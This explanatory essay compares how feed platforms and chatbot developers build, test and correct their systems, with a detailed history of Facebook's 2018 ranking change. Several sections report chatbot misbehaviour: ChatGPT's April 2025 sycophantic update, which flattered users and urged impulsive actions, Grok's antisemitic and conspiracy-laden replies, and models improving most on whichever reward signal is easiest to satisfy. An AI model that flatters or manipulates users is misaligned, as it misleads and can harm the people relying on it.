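# Do language-model developers steer their systems better than recommender platforms did?

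## How feeds and chatbots are built, changed and tested

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, according to an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Social media companies adopted recommender systems only in the 2010s, and now use them for Facebook's Feed, YouTube's recommendations and TikTok's For You page. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a language model, a neural network that writes new text in reply to what the user types.

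The owners of feeds and chatbots keep changing them after release, and a change to a system's training, prompt, code or ranking sometimes alters its behavior in ways they did not intend. Whether chatbot developers handle these behavior shifts better than the platforms did depends partly on how the systems are built, because some parts can be edited quickly while others take weeks of training to change.

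### How a feed chooses

According to Facebook (2021), when a user opens the app, the system first collects every post that a friend, group or followed page has shared since the last visit, plus older posts the user never reached. That comes to more than 1,000 posts per person per day. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500, larger neural networks score them, and a last pass mixes the types of content so that one video does not follow another. Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still gives the figure of 500.

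Engineers call the first cut candidate generation. It has to be fast but can be rough. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this stage favors recall over precision, because the ranking stage can move an irrelevant post down but cannot recover a good one that the first cut missed. In 2023 Twitter drew about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, and on average half of the posts in the finished timeline came from accounts the user followed. The music service in *Gryphon* (2026) ran more than 15 candidate generators, which together produced 10,000 tracks, and passed 3,000 of them to its ranker.

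Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate. It learns to do so from logs of what users did before. X (2026) lists fifteen such actions for its For You feed. Most are positive, such as liking, replying to, reposting or lingering over a post, but the list also includes blocking or muting the author and reporting the post.

The ranking objective turns these predictions into one number. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the general form:

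score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is usually the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the owner gives it. Some terms don't depend on the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules. Posts with the highest scores appear first, subject to filters and diversity rules.

The weights strongly affect how posts rank. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, the weights that Twitter published in March 2023 counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. In an invented example, one post has a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a retweet and 0.1% of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.027 = 0.097. Another has a 2% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, so it scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post ranks higher, although the user is five times less likely to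 like it. Cutting the weight on replies from 27 to 1 would reverse the order without changing any of the predictions.

Twitter's published code did not contain these numbers. The company stored them separately because engineers adjust them often, as Narayanan pointed out in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The points Facebook assigned to comments and reshares in 2018 were the same kind of weights.

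Choosing good weights is much harder than changing them. A platform's owner may want advertising revenue, or satisfied users who come back, but nobody can trace these outcomes to the decision to show one person one post. Narayanan explains that platforms use clicks and replies as a proxy because they are available immediately for every post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would keep users longest. Experiments would need to be numerous, large and long, and data from ordinary use have biases that analysts cannot credibly remove. According to the paper, the basic weighted sum also often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

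### Testing a feed

A team with a new model or a new set of weights first tests it offline, on stored data with no live users. If the results look good, the team runs an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. *Dionysius* (2017) describes how this works at LinkedIn, where the server looks up each visitor's experimental group and loads the matching model, so two people who open the same page at the same time can have it ranked by different models.

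According to *Recommender Systems* (2023), a live test typically lasts weeks, and the winning version becomes the working system. It also calls the weak or missing correlation between offline and online results an open challenge for the field. The decision therefore depends mostly on the live test.

The effects are usually small. *Gryphon* reports a seven-day side-by-side test of the music service's existing candidate generators and a single model built to replace them all. With the single model, listening time rose by 0.25%, which was not statistically significant. The share of active users rose by 0.43% and unfinished tracks fell by 1.3%, both statistically significant.

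A test of this kind measures only the metrics its owner chose, and only for the days it ran. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (2024) reports that a new candidate generator at Zalando, the online fashion retailer, raised engagement significantly. It also promoted fewer new items, made the rankings less diverse and had no significant effect on financial measures. Zalando still made it the baseline for the next test.

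The length of a test also limits what it can show. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the launch objective, which a team checks for one or two weeks, from the holdback objective, which it checks over six to twelve months against users who never received the new features. Company-wide goals, such as daily users or revenue, sit above these two, and the ranking objective sits below them. "The platform maximizes engagement" can refer to any of the four. Results can also reverse over time. When Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

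### How a chatbot gets its manner

During pre-training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of this process for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model's base stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). A pre-trained model can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

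Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot. The model first learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* then trains its models on pairs of better and worse answers, and finishes with reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how this last stage works for the same models. It alternates between a generator, which writes answers to a set of prompts, and a trainer, which adjusts the model based on how those answers scored. Writing the answers takes most of the time and energy.

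The scores come from reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Its signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written statement of intended behavior, and whether users like it. OpenAI gives each signal a relative weight, and says that the choice of signals and weights shapes the model's behavior at the end of training.

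In its simplest form, this is a weighted sum of several scores, like a feed's ranking objective, but the two sums are used at different times. A feed computes a new sum for every visit. An engineer who changes a weight can re-sort yesterday's candidates and see exactly how the order changes, but not how users and creators would respond to it. A chatbot's developer uses the sum during training, to guide a long series of adjustments to the network's parameters. The deployed model doesn't use the sum, so it has no weight on user approval that anyone could lower. To change the balance, the developer has to train the model again, and can then find out what the new balance did only by reading or testing the answers.

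Two further layers sit outside the trained network. One is the system prompt, standing text from the developer that the chatbot receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviors. The company revises it periodically, but the revisions do not apply to outside programmers who use Claude through its programming interface. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, and some chats use other versions. The published prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) opens with product information, starting with which version of Claude the user has selected.

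The harness is the product software around the model that manages its context, tools and settings. Anthropic's *Release notes* record a change to the harness on August 25, 2026, when the company extended Claude's memory across its chat and Cowork products and left it on by default for individual subscribers. Giving a model notes about the user at the start of a conversation can change its answers without further training.

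Developers test a new version in roughly the order that feed teams do, and OpenAI's checks before launch end with a small A/B test.

### What an owner can change quickly

Ranking weights and system prompts are stored numbers and text, so replacing them takes about as long as saving a file and waiting for the servers to load it. Changing anything inside a trained network takes longer, though how much longer varies widely.

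| Part | What a change requires | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking weights | An edit to stored numbers | Minutes to apply, one to two weeks to test |
| A feed's prediction models | Retraining on fresh logs | A day at Zalando; continuous for Twitter's main ranker |
| System prompt | An edit to text | Minutes to apply; OpenAI has done it in one night |
| Harness | A software release | Minutes for a setting, longer for a new feature |
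| Return to a saved model (rollback) | Moving users back to it | About 24 hours at OpenAI |
| Example answers, reward signals | New post-training | About 9 days for *Olmo 3* |
| Base model | New pre-training | About 47 days for *Olmo 3* |

The *Olmo 3* figures are for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, much smaller than the largest commercial systems, so they are better evidence of how training time is divided between stages than of how long other developers take. The proportions also depend on what one counts. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that post-training took only 0.3% to 0.5% of the total training computation for *Olmo 3*'s predecessor. *Olmo 3*'s post-training took nine days out of 56, a far larger share, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. By either measure, redoing the last stages takes much less time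 and computation than starting over, and OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year.

A company that can update its system quickly does not always do so. Twitter retrained its main ranking network continuously, but its engineers wrote in 2023 that the model ranking posts from followed accounts had last been trained several years earlier.

### Measuring steering

Steering is an owner's ability to foresee, detect, correct and publicly explain what its system does. Outsiders can look for evidence of all four. An owner showed foresight if, before release, it tested for the effect or named it in a written prediction, which has to be more specific than a general warning that surprises may happen. Detection time runs from the release of a change to the first record of someone at the company recognizing its effect. Correction time runs from that recognition until the effect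 is gone, which may be well after the company announces a fix. The measures of disclosure are how soon and how fully the owner explained the effect publicly, and whether it did so unprompted.

A company's intentions have to be considered separately from its ability to steer its system. If a company notices a harmful effect in March and removes it three years later, the delay is equally consistent with a long search for a remedy and with having one by April but thinking it too expensive. Narayanan leans toward the first explanation for feeds in general, because he thinks engineers have very little control over their algorithms' effects. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, stresses that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one.

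Internal records can sometimes show whether a company chose to keep an effect or couldn't remove it. A fix that worked in a test but never shipped suggests a choice, while a string of failed fixes suggests weak control. Quick reversals are also ambiguous, because a developer that withdraws an update within days may have excellent monitoring, or it may have received angry complaints and restored a saved copy of the old model. If the owner wanted the effect, producing it was not a failure of steering, however much harm it did.

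### Why the comparison is uneven

Feeds select what other people have made, while chatbots write their own answers. A feed's worst effects may therefore not be visible in any single post, because they build up across many users and as creators learn what ranks well and make more of it. Narayanan treats such effects as products of the algorithm and human behavior together, which researchers are far from being able to observe in full. A chatbot's fault can be visible in a single reply, which a user can copy and post. Feed owners therefore have the harder task in this respect, and slower progress would not by itself show that they are less skilled.

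Social feeds also have a longer record than chatbots. They have run on recommender systems for more than a decade, while ChatGPT has been public for less than four years, so an effect that takes five years to surface cannot yet be in the chatbot record. The chatbot cases that outsiders know about must be ones that somebody noticed quickly, which makes the average time developers take to detect and fix mistakes look shorter than it is.

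Finally, some companies run both feeds and chatbots. Google has YouTube and the Discover news feed as well as Gemini, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram as well as its own assistant. xAI, which develops Grok, is X's parent company, according to the technology site VentureBeat, as quoted in the trade publication PPC Land's coverage of X's January 2026 release of its feed code. X's feed now ranks posts with a network that its engineers adapted from the openly released Grok-1, so the feed and the chatbot also share some technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, which became known for chatbots and did not run a large social feed in the 2010s, differ from the older platforms in age, business model and public standing as well as product. Some of those differences disappear when one company runs both kinds of system.

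## Three answers and the points that divide them

People disagree about what to conclude when chatbots misbehave and companies repair them. Some think chatbot developers control their systems better than platforms controlled their feeds. Others think developers keep changing more while predicting less of what follows. A third group doubts that skill was ever the main problem, because Facebook could have fixed more than it did and chatbot companies have similar reasons to leave faults alone.

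Most of the writers who directly compare chatbots with feeds hold this last view. No one argues for better control or for a widening gap by comparing the two, so both cases are reconstructed here from separate remarks about chatbots and about feeds.

### Better control

The case for better control runs as follows:

1. A chatbot's faults show up in text that people can read.
2. Developers test each version before release, and after a failure they add tests for what they missed.
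3. They can remove a fault within days of noticing it.
4. They publish explanations of what went wrong.
5. Feed owners were slower to find faults, slower to fix them and more secretive about them.
6. Therefore chatbot developers steer their systems better than feed owners did.

Feeds make the first premise look strong. Narayanan points out that experiments can't detect some of their harms, since a feed that damages a country's politics, for example, does so for both groups in an A/B test. By contrast, when a chatbot praises a terrible business plan, the user can see the praise. The technology writer Jasmine Sun recounts in her newsletter, jasmi.news, how users noticed ChatGPT's fawning manner in April 2025 and then tested it with increasingly absurd prompts.

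The premises about testing and repair rest largely on what OpenAI published after that episode. Besides running the stored tests and the small A/B test, its staff chat with each new version before launch, and for some models they recruit people to try to provoke failures. Nathan Lambert (2025), a machine-learning researcher who writes about post-training, says in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals. After the failure, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It made these promises within a week of the rollback, and only later updates could show whether it kept them.

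Lambert says the whole episode lasted about three and a half days. OpenAI's chief executive has presented quick correction as a general policy. In a blog post about the company's video app, Sora, Altman (2025) told users to expect missteps and promised to "try to fix the missteps very quickly."

The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation relatively thin, but he likened the longer one that followed to a good outage post-mortem, the report engineers write after an online service goes down. Engineers who run large websites expect failures, so they watch for them, restore a working version, and write up the cause to prevent a repeat. If chatbot faults behave like outages, a developer can often be surprised and still steer well, so better control need not mean better prediction.

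Lambert points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of intended behavior, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so outsiders could tell that the update failed by the company's own standard. He would like every leading laboratory to publish one. Facebook's engineers had nothing similar for their feed, if Narayanan is right about how they thought. They tried to stay neutral toward all content that broke no rules, and relied on data to learn what users wanted. A company with no view of what should do well on its platform will find it hard to say when a ranking change has gone wrong.

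None of this evidence compares OpenAI with Facebook or YouTube, and most of it concerns one company and one update. The outage comparison is also imperfect, because restoring the old model does not help someone who has already acted on the sycophantic model's advice, while a website's users can usually carry on where they left off once it is back up. OpenAI acknowledged that the sycophantic model had urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

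### A widening gap

Someone who thinks that developers are losing ground can accept nearly everything in the case for better control except its conclusion. The argument is:

1. A small change to a model's training or instructions can alter behavior that the developer didn't mean to touch.
2. Changes that look harmless one at a time can do harm together.
3. Tests find only the faults that somebody thought to look for, and training grows more complicated faster than the tests do.
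4. Users therefore discover many faults first, and each new model brings new ones.
5. So developers can predict a shrinking share of the effects of what they change.

In *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, about Grok's antisemitic output in July 2025, the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci contrasts system prompts with ordinary computer code. Code gives a machine precise instructions, but a prompt gives only guidelines, and she writes that language models "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed." In her examples, xAI wanted Grok to be less "woke," Google wanted Gemini's pictures of people to be less white and male, and both companies got results that embarrassed them. Because the two companies had opposite aims, her argument is harder to dismiss as a complaint about Elon Musk. The Decoder (2025) suggested that Grok's earlier answers about the Holocaust may also have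 been a side effect of an instruction about a different subject.

The evidence for the second premise is OpenAI's April update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, and in 1,013 combinations of two or more. A developer needs to test only the combination it releases, but good results for each change are weak evidence about that combination, and its testers have to know what to look for.

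According to Lambert, OpenAI had made its training more complex faster than it extended its tests. He gives two reasons why such a gap is hard to close. First, when a developer trains a model on several reward signals at once, the model improves most on whichever is easiest to satisfy, which may not be the one the developer cares about most. Second, to test a chatbot that remembers its users, a developer would have to invent users who together cover the whole range of normal use, which Lambert considers almost impossible.

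OpenAI concedes part of the fourth premise. It wrote, "We can't predict every issue," and it expects to learn about subtle changes in tone or style from real use. Grok is the obvious example of faults that keep coming, and PolitiFact lists separate incidents in February, May and July 2025. Lambert also says odd models are common in the industry, although most are only slightly odd.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), describes an effect that would be harder still to foresee, because it would build up between a model and its users. Developers train models on people's preferences. The models' answers then influence those people, and the developers train on the altered preferences as if they were independent evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, users never arrive at the truth about a question if

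(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the language model gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives to the language model's. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues call the echo chambers of recommender systems the closest analogy, but note that feeds adapt to each user, while language models learn mostly from everyone together, so the whole population could end up in one echo chamber. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge would counteract this, and the paper leaves open which effect would be stronger.

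The word "widening" is the weakest part of the argument. Lambert's remark about complexity concerns a single update, and he is also impressed that such failures don't happen more often, given how little the laboratories can know in advance. Three incidents at xAI within six months show that faults recurred there, but not that developers in general predict less than they used to.

Comparing chatbot developers with recommender platforms also requires knowing how well the platforms predicted the effects of their changes. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that Facebook's attempt to fix its 2018 ranking change backfired, as the change itself had. If feeds were that unpredictable, chatbot developers could often be wrong about the effects of their own changes and still do no worse than the platforms did.

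### Owners' choice

Both of these arguments treat an owner's record as a measure of its ability. The third argument explains the record mainly by what owners wanted:

1. Feed owners often knew about harmful effects and about ways to reduce them, and declined because the remedies would cost money.
2. Chatbot developers can likewise reduce faults such as sycophancy when they decide to.
3. Chatbot companies also benefit from users who keep coming back.
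4. A company that can remove a fault but profits from it will tend to leave it in place.
5. So the difference between the two records mostly reflects how much the repairs cost, and it will shrink once chatbot repairs become expensive.

The first premise comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had held similar jobs at Google, Pinterest and Yelp. In the written *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer and wouldn't do it. She said that profit and safety repeatedly came into conflict at the company, and that it consistently chose profit. She also said the problems were solvable. Fortune (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury later determined that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health.

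Sun makes the second premise explicit and compares chatbots with feeds. She writes that OpenAI was able to make ChatGPT less obsequious and eventually did. In her view, safety conflicted with product goals, and what people say they want conflicted with what they reward with a thumbs-up. Companies test new versions on users and ship the ones that improve their target metrics, and a decade of social media has shown where this leads. Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media’s Original Sin* describes the same mistake by the makers of feeds, who assumed clicks revealed what people really wanted.

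In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks that companies made chatbots sycophantic for profit, and that nothing about the technology makes them so. He quotes researchers who found that users prefer flattering answers and that developers have therefore had little incentive to remove the flattery. He fears that the United States will fail to regulate chatbots, as it failed to regulate social media.

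The incentives have also become more alike. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains language models on user reactions such as a "Love" emoji, and describes recommender systems' engagement metrics as a foundation for the method. O'Brien (2025) reports in *OpenAI says it's worried about 'doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds'* that OpenAI launched a social video app in September 2025 while saying it worried about doomscrolling and addiction.

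OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher there for two years, resigned that week and explained why in an essay for The New York Times, reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT wrote. Hitzig expected the first version to follow these rules but worried about later ones. Facebook had also begun with promises, including user votes on its policies, and had gradually dropped them as its advertising business grew.

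Lambert disagrees with this reading of the sycophancy episode and thinks it was a plain error in training and testing. He reports that respected people in the field believed OpenAI had made the change on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. But people who train chatbots' behavior at several laboratories had told him that retaining users wasn't "remotely on their radar." He also argues that longer use raises OpenAI's computing costs. That argument is weaker now, because the advertisements that came nine months later can turn extra use into revenue.

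His point about intentions is sounder, but it answers only part of the argument. Sun's explanation works if the company let users' approval decide whether to launch, as OpenAI says it did, even if nobody there wanted a sycophantic chatbot. In her account, what Lambert calls an error in evaluation is a normal result of running a product company.

A different doubt concerns the first premise. Narayanan accepts that money explains some of the platforms' inaction, but he notes that bad press had hurt their reputations and that staff had tried to do better. He thinks the platforms' reliance on experiments that couldn't detect slow or collective harms held them back. Haugen could be right that Facebook's leaders rejected safer designs and still be too confident that those designs would have worked.

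### What would settle it

The three arguments give different answers to six questions. The table shows what kind of finding would support each argument.

| Question | Better control | Widening gap | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did owners lack foresight or will? | Staff foresaw the fault and prevented it | Nobody inside foresaw it | Managers knew a remedy and declined it |
| Can developers predict the effects of training? | Their forecasts of side effects improve | Surprises per update increase | They foresaw the effect and called it a surprise |
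| Do readable outputs help? | Staff find faults by reading samples | Faults emerge only across many conversations | Staff find faults and managers leave them |
| Do tests forecast deployment? | Good results hold up after release | Good results often precede failures | Tests raise an alarm and managers launch anyway |
| Does reversal work? | The fault stays out of later versions | It returns in another form | Cheap repairs come fast, costly ones slowly |
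| Is disclosure reliable? | Internal records match public accounts | Accounts are honest but the cause stays uncertain | Internal records contradict public accounts |

Even with good records, it is hard to tell a lack of foresight from a lack of will. Narayanan traces the engineers' lack of control partly to their own principles of staying neutral toward content and trusting the algorithm. If he is right, Facebook's inability was partly the result of its earlier choices. A record of failed repairs would then be evidence that the company couldn't fix its feed at the time, but it wouldn't show that the company had no choice.

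The number of incidents is a poor guide to predictability. Suppose a developer releases ten updates in one year and two cause surprises, then releases forty the next year and four cause surprises. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 20% to 10%. Outsiders usually learn about the failures and seldom about the uneventful updates, so they tend to see only the doubling. Forecasts that developers write down before release would be better evidence, provided they name specific side effects.

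Being able to read a model's answers may help less than proponents of the case for better control assume. Cheng (2025) argues that a single exchange is often not enough to tell whether a reply is flattery, because a personal question has no correct answer to check the reply against. A reply may also flatter users by contradicting them, as when someone confesses to doing wrong and is told they did nothing wrong. In the research that Schneier discusses, participants found sycophantic and balanced answers equally neutral. If this is typical, users will complain about crude flattery but miss subtler flattery, and developers will have to look for it across many conversations, much as a platform would with a feed.

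On testing, the April 2025 update fits more than one column of the table. The stored tests and the A/B test had looked good, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and the company launched anyway. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over these testers. Whether he is right depends on how often the same testers have misgivings about updates that turn out fine. If they rarely do, OpenAI ignored a reliable warning, which it can correct by giving the testers more say. If they have misgivings about every second update, their misgivings in April were little better than chance, and the company had no reliable warning.

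A rollback can succeed without removing the underlying tendency. OpenAI withdrew its update in April 2025, and a year later Schneier still described all the leading chatbots as sycophantic. The restored version of GPT-4o was more balanced than the update, but not necessarily free of sycophancy. The strongest support for the choice argument would be evidence that developers take days to withdraw a model that users are mocking but years to change one that users enjoy too much, since a lack of ability would be unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison needs faults that are about equally hard to fix, because a costly repair may also be difficult.

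Almost all of these findings depend on what companies disclose, and chatbot developers differ in how much they disclose. OpenAI named the reward signal it suspects and admitted to overruling its testers. xAI blamed Grok's "white genocide" replies on an unauthorized change to the prompt. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's statement, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes it as short on details. OpenAI's fuller account is more useful, but outsiders can't verify either company's account from the text alone. Haugen made the same complaint about Facebook, saying that nobody outside the company could test its claims about its own safety.

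OpenAI's motives are disputed. People who train chatbots told Lambert that they don't think about retention, while Hitzig cites reports that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users. These accounts could both be accurate if the people who train the models and the people who approve launches look at different numbers. Settling the question would require internal documents that record why managers approved each update.

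## Facebook and YouTube: what the owners knew and when they acted

Some documents of this kind about Facebook's feed are public because Frances Haugen disclosed them to US authorities in 2021. They cover one ranking change from the weeks when staff chose its weights to a meeting more than two years later, where chief executive Mark Zuckerberg declined to extend a fix. Less is public about YouTube, and most of the available figures come from the company.

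### Why Facebook changed its feed

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the new ranking would favor posts likely to start conversations. He warned that publishers could lose reach and traffic, and said Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. Zuckerberg cited research that watching video passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

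The company also had a motive it publicized less. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, that comments, likes and reshares fell throughout 2017, and that users had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined."

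The two motives were compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But the documents make clear that Facebook set out to get more comments and reshares, and nothing in them suggests that it set out to make political argument nastier.

### The points

Staff built the new measure, called meaningful social interactions or MSI, in just over a month at the end of 2017. Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how they chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analyzed experiments that gave some users extra likes or comments, to estimate how much each kind of feedback encouraged people to post again. A comment could therefore earn a high weight because it kept its recipient posting, regardless of its effect on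 other readers.

Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens. (Metz gives 15 points for accepting an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz give 30.) Facebook could then multiply the total by a factor based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

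Suppose, ignoring the multipliers, that one post gets 1,000 likes and 10 long comments:

1,000 × 1 + 10 × 30 = 1,300

Another gets 200 likes and 100 long comments:

200 × 1 + 100 × 30 = 3,200

The second post earns about two and a half times as many points from less than a third as many interactions. The content of a comment did not affect its score, so a long insult was worth as much as long congratulations. The multipliers offered some protection, though they would not lower the score of a quarrel among friends. If everyone who interacted with the second post were a stranger to its author, its score would fall to 960, below that of the first post at full value.

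Before launch, Facebook tried three strengths of the new measure on a subset of users. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CNN that a change this large needed thousands of different tests. More tests of the same kind might still have missed the worst effect, because publishers and political parties had little reason to rewrite their posts until the new ranking reached their whole audience.

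### What staff learned afterwards

The change improved the measures that had worried Facebook. Comments fell more slowly, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose. Both could be correct if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook.

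The first signs of harm came within months. In the summer of 2018 Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had gotten worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

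In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the ranking change. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in Stars and Stripes (2021), Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

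These are the parties' own estimates, and a party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame an algorithm. But parties in different countries made the same complaint, which makes it more credible, because they faced different opponents and different news but the same ranking formula. Measurements from outside Facebook are harder to interpret. A research firm reported that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could account for much of the increase.

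Data scientists traced part of the problem to reshares, where misinformation, toxic posts and violence were unusually common. In April 2019, one of the data scientists proposed that Facebook reduce the spread of "deep reshares," posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

### The repair and its limits

Staff then found a more specific cause, a part of the ranking called downstream MSI. When choosing posts for a user, the system gave extra credit to a post if it predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would also comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this credit for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made this change for both subjects in the spring of 2020, when it was already making changes in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar.

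Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed removing the credit more widely. In an April 2020 memo about her meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." She reported that he was willing to test the idea, but that Facebook would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Zuckerberg's condition, that repairing MSI must not lower it, was hard to meet. Downstream MSI existed to promote posts that people would comment on and share, so removing it would probably reduce the comments and shares that MSI counted.

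The narrower repair was also limited to posts that Facebook's software recognized as civic or health content. An undated internal Facebook plan proposed removing the credit from all content because the civic classifier missed too much in many at-risk countries. The plan describes the effects on misinformation as proven, but it also calls for continuing to measure them, along with growth.

*Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a post that Facebook kept updating, describes the company's next steps. In February 2021 Facebook began showing less political content to a small percentage of users in four countries. In August it expanded tests that ranked political posts with less weight on how likely users were to comment on or share them. It applied the change worldwide, but only to political content, on July 19, 2022, more than three years after its researchers had recorded the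 European parties' complaints.

### Facebook's reply

After The Wall Street Journal published its report in September 2021, a Facebook spokesperson responded, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." In the statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that research showed interacting with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. In an internal memo, Facebook also argued that polarization had declined in several countries where many people use social media.

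These points are reasonable answers to the charge that Facebook caused political polarization. But the company's own researchers had claimed only that the 2018 formula gave publishers and parties a reason to be more negative. That could be true even in a country where polarization was falling for other reasons.

Facebook also argued that a company simply trying to increase use would not have made a change that reduced the time people spent on its platform, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products*. This supports the view that its stated aim was sincere. But in 2017 its staff were worried about falling comments and about people leaving. Comments and daily users then rose, so giving up some viewing time was not much of a sacrifice.

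Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw the feed's ranking, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such effects as efficiently as possible. The team found them, but the memos cast doubt on whether it had the authority to act on its findings.

### Two earlier warnings

In 2017 Facebook started counting each reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes. In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) report that an employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts in this way could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible."

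Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That year employees proposed counting some reactions as no more than a like, or as nothing, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to do this worldwide. One employee later explained that the company had been cautious because it did not want to distinguish between emotions. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 points and then, in September, cut the weight of the angry one to zero. A planning document from that July, quoted by Metz, shows that staff had consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend publicly.

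After the cut to zero, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or graphically violent content. The company's own data showed that they were as active on Facebook as before.

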